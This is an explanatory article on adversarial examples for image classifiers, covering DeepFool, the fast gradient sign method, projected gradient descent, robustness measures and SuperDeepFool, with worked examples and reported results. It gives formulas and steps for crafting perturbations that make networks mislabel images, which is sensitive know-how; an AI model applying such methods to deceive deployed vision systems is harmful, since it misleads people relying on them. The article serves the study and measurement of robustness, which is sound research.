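# How small input changes fool neural networks: DeepFool, universal perturbations and the geometry of decision boundaries

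## Adversarial examples and how a classifier's robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a neural network labels a picture "whale", but labels it "turtle" after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Almost all image networks trained in the ordinary way are vulnerable to this, including the most accurate ones. From 2015 on, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi, Pascal Frossard and their colleagues at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, studied this weakness geometrically. They asked how far an input lies from the decision boundary (the surface where the network's answer changes), in which direction the nearest point on the boundary lies, and how the boundary curves.

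### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point x in a space with one dimension per number. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in d = 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually scale the values to lie between 0 and 1. Other common collections are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and ImageNet, which contains photographs that most experiments sort into 1,000 classes.

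A classifier is a function f that turns an input x into a score for each of c classes, f₁(x), …, f_c(x). The label is the class with the highest score, k̂(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x). If a picture scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, the label is "cat", even though the margin is only 0.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss L(x, y), which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability.

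The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel value. If the number is 2, increasing the pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses ∇ₓL to change the image.

Suppose someone gradually changes the cat picture until "cat" and "dog" both score 3.9. The picture is now on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two scores are equal. The boundary divides the input space into classification regions, each with one label. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that for most networks used in practice, nobody can write these regions down as a formula. Researchers therefore have to probe the boundary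 point by point.

### How large is a change?

A perturbation r is a list of d numbers added to an image x to give x + r. A norm measures the perturbation's size, and three are in common use. For example, if an image has four values and r = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the ℓ2 norm of r is its Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any value, 0.04. Its ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values that change, here 2.

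The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank changes to a real image very differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The single switch is therefore the smaller change by ℓ2 and the smallest possible by ℓ0, but it is about 30 times larger than the uniform shift by ℓ∞.

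### The discovery of 2013

Attacks on machine learning systems are older than today's neural networks. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to spam filters, which senders evaded by adding characters to their messages. They also describe early gradient-based attacks on handwritten digits, in which a person could easily spot the tampering.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that the changes needed to fool a deep network could be practically invisible, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". For a given image, they picked a wrong label and searched for the shortest perturbation r that would produce it while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used a numerical optimiser that balanced the length of r against the loss for the wrong label.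 They altered a set of photographs that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly, and it then labelled them all "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 reduced the accuracy of a small network with 1.64% test error to zero. Digits under random noise of strength 1 were hardly legible to a person, but were still classified correctly 51% of the time. Perturbations also carried over between networks. Those computed for a slightly larger network, with an average size of 0.065, fooled the small one on 20.3% of images, while random noise of size 0.1 fooled it on none. Some perturbations even fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so they are unlikely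 to be an accident of one training run.

### Two standard attacks

The optimiser of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. For a linear score w·x, this is the strongest attack possible within an ℓ∞ limit of ε, because all n inputs shift the score in the same direction. The total shift is εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. If m = 0.1 and each of 3,072 pixel values moves by only 0.01, the score moves by about 3. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

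The step also works on deep networks, even though they are not linear. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network mislabel 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For one ImageNet photograph, they needed only ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of the same kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

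xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any point that has strayed outside the limit back to the nearest allowed one. Say a pixel value starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and the gradient stays positive. Three steps take the value to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a loss surface that curves, which a single step cannot.

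An attack of this kind could still get stuck at a poor solution. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist that gradient methods would not find.

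Adversarial training uses such attacks as a defence. Each training step perturbs the images to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + r, y) over the data, where the maximum is over all perturbations r within the limit.

### Distance and robust accuracy

There are two usual ways to put a number on a network's robustness. One is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label:

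Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" defines Δ(x) as the length of the smallest change to an image x that alters the classifier's label. It measures robustness by dividing Δ(x) by the length of the image and averaging over the data: ρ_adv = E[Δ(x)/‖x‖₂]. For GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, the DeepFool algorithm gave an estimate of 0.0019, which means that a change about one five-hundredth as long as the image was enough, on average, to alter the label.

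The other measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation no larger than a limit ε chosen in advance.

Five invented distances show how the two are related. Suppose two networks label the same five images correctly, and each image has length 10.

| Network | Distances to the boundary | ρ_adv | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 |
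|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 3.0 | 0.10 | 60% | 20% |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.07 | 100% | 0% |

Network A has the larger average distance because one image lies very far from the boundary. At ε = 0.5 that image counts no more than any other, and B has the higher robust accuracy. At ε = 1, A has the higher robust accuracy. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε is exactly the mean distance (1.0 for A, 0.7 for B), while robust accuracy at a given ε is the height of the curve there.

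The two measures also differ because Δ(x) uses the network's original label, even if it is wrong, while robust accuracy uses the true label. If A had mislabelled, even before any perturbation, the image farthest from its decision boundary, its ρ_adv would still be 0.10, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 would drop to 40%.

Such reversals happen with real networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested four defended CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ limits. The adversarially trained network was the best of the four at ε = 1/255, with 62% robust accuracy, and the worst at 8/255, with 8%. Another network, trained with a different robust loss, fell from 57% to 27%. Of 22 robustness papers they checked from three leading conferences, 12 gave results for a single limit. Risse and colleagues recommend publishing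 the whole curve of robust accuracy against the limit, which seems right whenever two curves cross. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, argues more broadly that distances and robust accuracies each capture only one projection of a richer structure, and that neither shows how the vulnerable regions form as the limit grows.

Both measures can make a network look more robust than it is, because they depend on finding the right perturbation. A search that misses the shortest one overstates the distance, and if an attack misses a perturbation that exists within ε, a vulnerable input is counted as robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a standard benchmark, *RobustBench*, for this reason. It relies on AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as an ensemble of four attack methods with no parameters to tune. AutoAttack can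 also miss perturbations. One CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10% and moved it out of first place.

### Robustness and generalisation

Generalisation means accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Researchers estimate it by measuring accuracy on unaltered images held back from training. Robustness concerns how a network labels images very close to each original, including ones that no camera would ever produce. A network can generalise well without being robust. The ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench list labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255. The top entry as of April 2026 labels 93.68% correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack.

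The distance to the boundary also doesn't simply follow test accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 networks, and the less accurate one had the more distant boundary, with a ρ_adv of 0.030 at 22.6% test error compared with 0.023 at 11.5%. On MNIST, the more accurate network had the more distant boundary, with a ρ_adv of 0.20 at 1% error compared with 0.11 at 1.7%. The networks in each pair also differ in architecture, so these results cannot isolate a cause. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measuring two related architectures on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The training method, ordinary or adversarial, affected the distance far more than architecture or test accuracy did. Whether making a network more robust lowers its accuracy is a separate question, on which researchers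 disagree.

### Robustness as a geometric property

Moosavi-Dezfooli and Fawzi did their early work at EPFL in Signal Processing Laboratory 4, which Frossard led. The title of Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, describes this line of research.

Much of the field began with security. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, first specify a set of allowed perturbations, which represents the attacker's power, and then look for a network that withstands all of them. Robust accuracy fits that approach, with ε as the attacker's strength, but the distance Δ(x) involves no such limit. Its average still depends on the norm and the images used, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, in a review from the same Lausanne circle, slightly overstate the point when they say that robustness in this sense becomes "purely a property of the classifier". But their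 view explains why the Lausanne group used attacks as measuring instruments. Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to it, so each one the group computed located a point on the boundary and gave the boundary's orientation there.

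## DeepFool and the nearest decision boundary

DeepFool, an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016, estimates how far an input lies from the decision boundary by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes its label. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives this perturbation exactly. A deep network isn't linear, but it is roughly linear close to any one input, so DeepFool applies the formula to a linear approximation of the network, moves the input, and repeats until the label changes.

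### The exact formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes a single score, f(x) = wᵀx + b, where w is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and wᵀx is the sum of each weight times the matching input value. The sign of f(x) determines the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane, its flat counterpart, in higher ones.

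Adding r to the input changes the score by wᵀr. Among all perturbations of a given length, those parallel to w change the score the most, by ‖w‖₂ per unit of length. The score has to change by |f(x)| to reach zero, so the shortest route has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ and meets the boundary at a right angle:

r*(x) = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). Then f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, so the distance is 20/5 = 4. The minimal perturbation is −(20/25) · (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2). It moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

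A high score does not by itself mean that the boundary is far away. Doubling w and b raises f(x) to 40 without moving the boundary. The distance is still 4 because ‖w‖₂ has doubled as well.

### Curved boundaries and Newton's method

For a nonlinear f, DeepFool replaces the weights w with the gradient ∇f at the current point xᵢ. The linear approximation is f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀr, and the formula above gives the shortest step to the place where the approximation equals zero:

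rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²,  xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ

The loop stops when f changes sign, and the estimate of the minimal perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

With a single input value, this is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0, in which each step is −f(x)/f′(x). With d input values there is still only one equation, so the solutions form a surface, the decision boundary. Numerical analysts call this version of Newton's method the normal flow algorithm. Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, proved that, for a single equation, it converges to a solution if the gradient changes smoothly and stays away from zero, and f is close enough to zero at the starting point. Levin and Ben-Israel (2001), in *Directional Newton methods in n variables*, showed that convergence is quadratic for steps along or near the gradient, so once the error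 is small, each step roughly squares it.

These theorems guarantee a point on the boundary, but not necessarily the nearest one. Walker and Watson point out that, because the solutions are not isolated, it is impossible to predict which one the method will reach. The theorems' conditions also fit deep networks only loosely, because many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and their gradients jump wherever a value crosses zero.

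The steps can also approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. In the linear example, this lengthens the perturbation from 4 to 4.08 and lowers the score from 0 to −0.4, which changes the label.

### Why the steps can miss the nearest point

DeepFool can reach the decision boundary at a point that isn't the nearest one, as a small example shows. Let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, so that the boundary is an ellipse, and start outside it at (3, 1). The gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂). At the start, f = 9 + 4 − 4 = 9 and the gradient is (6, 8), whose squared length is 100. The first step is −(9/100) · (6, 8) = (−0.54, −0.72), which leads to (2.46, 0.28). Later steps are computed the same way.

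| Steps taken | Point | f | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | (2.46, 0.28) | 2.37 | 0.90 |
| 2 | (2.06, 0.10) | 0.29 | 1.30 |
| 3 | (1.99, 0.09) | 0.005 | 1.36 |
| 4 | (1.99, 0.09) | 0.000002 | 1.36 |

The value of f falls very quickly, as the theory predicts. But the nearest point on the ellipse is about (1.91, 0.30), which is 1.30 from the start. DeepFool's perturbation is about 5% longer than that, even before the extra 2% is added.

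The error comes from the first step, which points steeply downwards because f gives x₂² four times the weight of x₁², and so moves the point too far down. Each later step takes the shortest route from the current point to the approximate boundary, but none shortens the total distance from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore call the algorithm greedy and say that it may not find the optimal perturbation.

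The shortest perturbation that reaches a smooth boundary must be parallel to the normal vector at the point where it meets the boundary. In this example, the two directions differ by about 32 degrees, so the perturbation cannot be the shortest. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network and found that its perturbations often aren't parallel to the normal, so they added a correcting step.

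The ellipse also shows why the extra 2% is necessary. Because f curves upwards, every step stops slightly short of the boundary, so f stays positive however many steps the algorithm takes. Stretching the perturbation by 2% after the third step is enough to cross the boundary.

### Many classes and other norms

With c classes, an input can leave its classification region in up to c − 1 ways, one for each rival class. If the classifier is linear, the region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and each face belongs to one rival. Write k̂ for the original label and k for a rival. The two scores tie where f_k − f_k̂ = 0. This difference is itself a linear function, so the two-class formula gives the distance to the tie:

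|f_k(x) − f_k̂(x)| / ‖w_k − w_k̂‖₂

The minimal perturbation moves the input straight to the nearest face. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces w_k and w_k̂ with the gradients ∇f_k and ∇f_k̂ at the current point. It recomputes every distance at each step, so the rival class it moves toward can change between steps.

The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. Suppose a picture scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 3.1 for "fox". If the difference between the "dog" and "cat" gradients has length 0.1, the estimated distance to "dog" is 0.3/0.1 = 3. If the difference between the "fox" and "cat" gradients has length 0.5, the estimated distance to "fox" is 1.0/0.5 = 2. DeepFool would step towards "fox", because the gap between the "fox" and "cat" scores closes faster.

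At each step, DeepFool computes one gradient per class to check every rival, which means 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, lets users limit the number of classes DeepFool tests and the number of steps it takes. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, also note that DeepFool cannot aim for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen, because it only looks for the nearest change of label.

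The same approach works for other norms. If ‖r‖_p is the size of the perturbation, the largest change in score per unit of size is the dual norm ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The distance to a flat boundary is then |f(x)|/‖w‖_q, and for p > 1 the minimal perturbation is

r = −f(x) · |w|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w) / ‖w‖_q^q

where |w|^(q−1) and sign(w) act on each entry separately and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Setting p = q = 2 gives back the earlier formula.

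For the ℓ∞ norm, q = 1, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the linear example above, ‖w‖₁ = 7, so the distance is 20/7 ≈ 2.86. Both input values fall by 2.86, from (3, 4) to about (0.14, 1.14). For a linear classifier, this step has the same direction as the fast gradient sign step, but the formula also sets its length for each input. With more than two classes, DeepFool also uses the dual norm to choose the nearest rival class.

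### The 2015 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. They tested six networks: LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a fully connected network for MNIST; LeNet and Network in Network (NIN) for CIFAR-10; and CaffeNet and GoogLeNet for ImageNet. The table gives each method's estimate of the average robustness ρ_adv and its running time per image. A smaller estimate is closer to the true value, because no attack can find a perturbation shorter than the minimal one.

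| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | 2013 optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
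| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool's main gain over the 2013 optimiser was speed. It took a small fraction of the time, usually reaching a new label in fewer than three steps, and its perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times come from a 2015 laptop, and the ImageNet times from different hardware. The speed made it practical to measure large networks, and these were the first such figures for ImageNet classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool these classifiers. Their own averages are somewhat larger, at about 1/370 of the image's length for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet.

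DeepFool was slower than the fast gradient sign method, but its perturbations were shorter by a factor of 3.5 to 5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 13 on CaffeNet and 25 on GoogLeNet.

### Was the comparison fair?

The experiment made the fast gradient sign method look worse than it is, partly because it measured perturbations by the ℓ2 norm. That method changes every pixel value by the same amount, which keeps the ℓ∞ norm small but makes the ℓ2 norm larger than necessary, since pixels that hardly affect the score change as much as the ones that matter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method by ℓ∞, dividing the largest change to any pixel value by the largest value in the image.

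| Network | Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.8 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 1.9 |

DeepFool still did better on all four, but only by a factor of about two to three.

The other choice affects both tables. DeepFool computed a separate length for each image, whereas the fast gradient sign method used a single ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. Even the easiest images therefore received a perturbation large enough for a fairly difficult one. Suppose ten images lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0 from the boundary. Their mean distance is 0.55, but even an attack that always found the best direction would need a length of 0.9 to fool the network on nine of them, so this procedure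 would overstate the mean distance by about 64%.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, removed this handicap by searching for the smallest successful ε for each image. They reported median squared ℓ2 sizes, whose square roots give typical perturbation lengths. DeepFool's were still shorter on all five networks they tested, by a factor of about 3.1 on MNIST, 2.1 on CIFAR-10, and 2.3 to 4.3 on three ImageNet networks.

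Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, came even closer to a like-for-like test by using a different version of the gradient step for each norm. On an ordinary MNIST network, the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations was 1.4 for the single gradient step and 1.2 for DeepFool, and the median ℓ∞ sizes were 0.10 and 0.08. The difference was larger on harder images, which the medians don't show. With ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, the network kept 48% accuracy against the gradient step but only 18% against DeepFool.

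DeepFool therefore does improve on a single gradient step, but the factors of 13 and 25 on ImageNet partly reflect how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the comparison. The comparison with the 2013 optimiser doesn't have this problem, because that method also searched for a separate perturbation for each image.

### Training on DeepFool's perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues next tested whether their perturbations could make networks more robust. They trained three copies of each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at half the previous learning rate. One copy was trained only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and the third on the original images. The perturbed images stayed the same throughout.

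Training on DeepFool's images raised ρ_adv by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on NIN, and even one extra epoch produced a clear gain. Training on fast gradient sign images could lower ρ_adv. Accuracy on unaltered test images showed a similar pattern.

| Network | Original images | DeepFool images | Fast gradient sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
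| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 or 3 before training a network on them. The network became less robust as the perturbations grew. They also showed a handwritten "1" that looks closer to a "7" after a magnified perturbation. Such an image is still labeled "1" in training, so the network learns the wrong label for it.

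This experiment supports their explanation, since it changed only the length of the perturbations and kept their direction the same. It doesn't show that fast gradient sign images are useless for training. In the measurements above, the perturbations for LeNet on MNIST were on average as long as the images, and a smaller ε might have worked better. Goodfellow and colleagues had lowered their MNIST error from 0.94% to 0.84% by training with the method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that result and attributed the difference to the earlier work having changed the loss function instead of fine-tuning on perturbed images.

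A more serious weakness is that DeepFool both supplied the training images and measured the improvement. A network might learn to resist DeepFool in particular while its boundary hardly moved. In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) repeated the fine-tuning on four networks and measured the results with several attacks. DeepFool's estimate of ρ_adv rose by 46% and 28% on two MNIST networks and 18% and 25% on two CIFAR-10 networks. The next table gives the average perturbation lengths found before and after training by DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower optimisation method. The last column gives accuracy under projected gradient descent, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

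| Network | Length by DeepFool | Length by Carlini–Wagner | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.81 → 1.17 | 0.84 → 1.17 | 1.2% → 4.1% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.48 → 1.90 | 1.40 → 1.71 | 26.2% → 50.7% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 21.3% → 27.1% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.41 → 0.48 | 34.4% → 45.5% |

Every network improved against all three attacks, so the gain was not just resistance to DeepFool. But on each network, the gain in length was larger when measured with DeepFool than with Carlini–Wagner. On ConvNet, for example, the average length rose by 17% with DeepFool and 7% with Carlini–Wagner. The fully connected network was also still almost defenceless against projected gradient descent. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly on all four networks, by between 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points, which agrees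 with the 2015 result.

Yan and colleagues also found that as this kind of fine-tuning went on, accuracy rose but robustness fell. This is likely because the perturbed images were computed for the original network and no longer lay near the boundary once training had moved it. Their own method avoids this by recomputing the perturbations as the weights change. Because every DeepFool step is an explicit formula, they could include the perturbation's length in the training loss and adjust the weights to increase that length. This raised ρ_adv from 0.111 to 0.225 on the fully connected MNIST network.

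### When an attack misjudges robustness

The fine-tuning results are meaningful only if the attack used to measure robustness is accurate. To show how an inaccurate attack can mislead, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again fine-tuned NIN on fast gradient sign images, with a learning rate 90% lower. After each epoch, they measured its robustness relative to the original network with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness after the first epoch. The cruder fast gradient sign method missed that loss, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly judged whether the first epoch helped or harmed the network. It also exaggerated the effect of later training.

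DeepFool can also overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, because an adversarial example gives only an upper bound on that distance. In experiments reported in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), the fast gradient sign method worked poorly for points far from the training data, where the gradients were close to zero.

Small gradients are a particular problem for DeepFool because its step length is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂. If the score is 20 and the gradient has length 0.1, the next step has length 200, even if a boundary point lies at a distance of 1. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradients around each input without moving the boundary much, which is known as gradient masking.

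Schott and colleagues got very different estimates of the distance to the decision boundary from two attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. DeepFool gave a median ℓ2 distance of 9.0. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, which uses only the network's final labels and no gradients, found perturbations with a median length of 1.4. With perturbations of up to 1.5, the network appeared to keep 91% accuracy under DeepFool but kept only 37% under the Boundary Attack. On the ordinary network, both attacks gave a median of 1.2, close to the 1.1 that Schott and colleagues got by using the smallest perturbation that any of their ℓ2 attacks found for each image.

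Sometimes DeepFool finds no perturbation. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) allowed it 100 steps and still did not reach a 100% fooling rate on defended networks. Such failures complicate the average robustness ρ_adv, because leaving out the failed images may remove those farthest from the decision boundary, while giving them an infinite distance makes the mean infinite. Schott and colleagues counted failures as infinite and reported medians, which stay finite if the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

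Researchers still use DeepFool to compare defended networks. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) applies it to adversarially trained networks and to networks that filter images, compress them as JPEGs or reduce the number of brightness levels. Reducing brightness levels rounds pixel values, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A large DeepFool distance for such a network may reflect only the zero gradient, so the distance needs to be measured again with an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as the Boundary Attack.

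## Later searches for small perturbations

A minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary and, where the boundary is smooth, is perpendicular to it. DeepFool's perturbations often have neither property, and later attacks find shorter perturbations. Other attacks use the same geometric approach when the attacker can change only a few pixels, can only rotate or shift the image, or can see only the network's final label.

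### How far DeepFool falls short

To check the first property, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, multiplying each by a factor γ below 1. A minimal perturbation stops working if it is shortened at all. On a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, DeepFool's fooling rate dropped sharply only at around γ = 0.9, meaning that many perturbations were about 10% too long. The extra 2% that DeepFool adds on purpose explains only part of this. DeepFool also stops at the first point with a new label, and its last step can carry the input well past the boundary.

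For the second property, they computed the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which approximates the normal to the decision boundary. A cosine of 1 means the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, and 0 means it is parallel. The table also includes results for their own attack, SuperDeepFool.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
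| LeNet | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

DeepFool did well on the small LeNet, but on the two larger networks its perturbations were about 80 degrees away from the normal vector of the decision boundary. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were still about 40 degrees away, so they are probably not minimal either.

DeepFool's perturbations are longer than necessary more because they point in the wrong direction than because they overshoot the boundary. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trimmed them back to the boundary on the WideResNet, their typical length fell from 0.19 to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for SuperDeepFool's trimmed perturbations.

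### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues presented SuperDeepFool at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes, which gives a point x. It then computes the gradient ∇f at x, where f is the new class's score minus the original class's score, and moves to

x ← x₀ + [(x − x₀)ᵀ∇f / ‖∇f‖₂²] ∇f

where x₀ is the original input. This step, the projection, treats the boundary as a flat surface that passes through x at right angles to ∇f, and finds the point on that surface nearest to x₀. If the new point has the original label, the algorithm runs DeepFool again from there. Otherwise it stops, and a line search trims any excess length.

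For example, suppose x₀ = (0, 0), DeepFool ends at (3, 1), and the gradient there is (1, 1). The factor in brackets is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the projection moves the point to (2, 2). The perturbation's length falls from 3.16 to 2.83. In general, the projection multiplies the length by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, which is 0.89 here.

Because the projection starts again from x₀, it can remove errors in direction left by DeepFool's early steps if the boundary is nearly flat. It may not help on a strongly curved boundary. In the earlier example of the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, DeepFool starts at (3, 1) and reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.36, compared with the true minimum of 1.30. The projection shortens the perturbation to 1.15, which is too short to reach the boundary, and the next run of DeepFool reaches it at 1.38. Another round of projection and DeepFool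 gives 1.39. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify the projection with earlier evidence that the boundaries of image networks are nearly flat around the data.

They also proved two propositions. The first resembles Walker and Watson's theorem: under similar conditions on the gradient, DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if the input is close enough to it. The condition for "close enough" compares a distance with the square of a distance, so whether it holds can depend on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. This suggests that the published condition needs correcting. The second proposition concerns repeating the projection alone. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of an angle, so either that angle shrinks to zero, as it should, or the perturbation does and the input returns to where it started.

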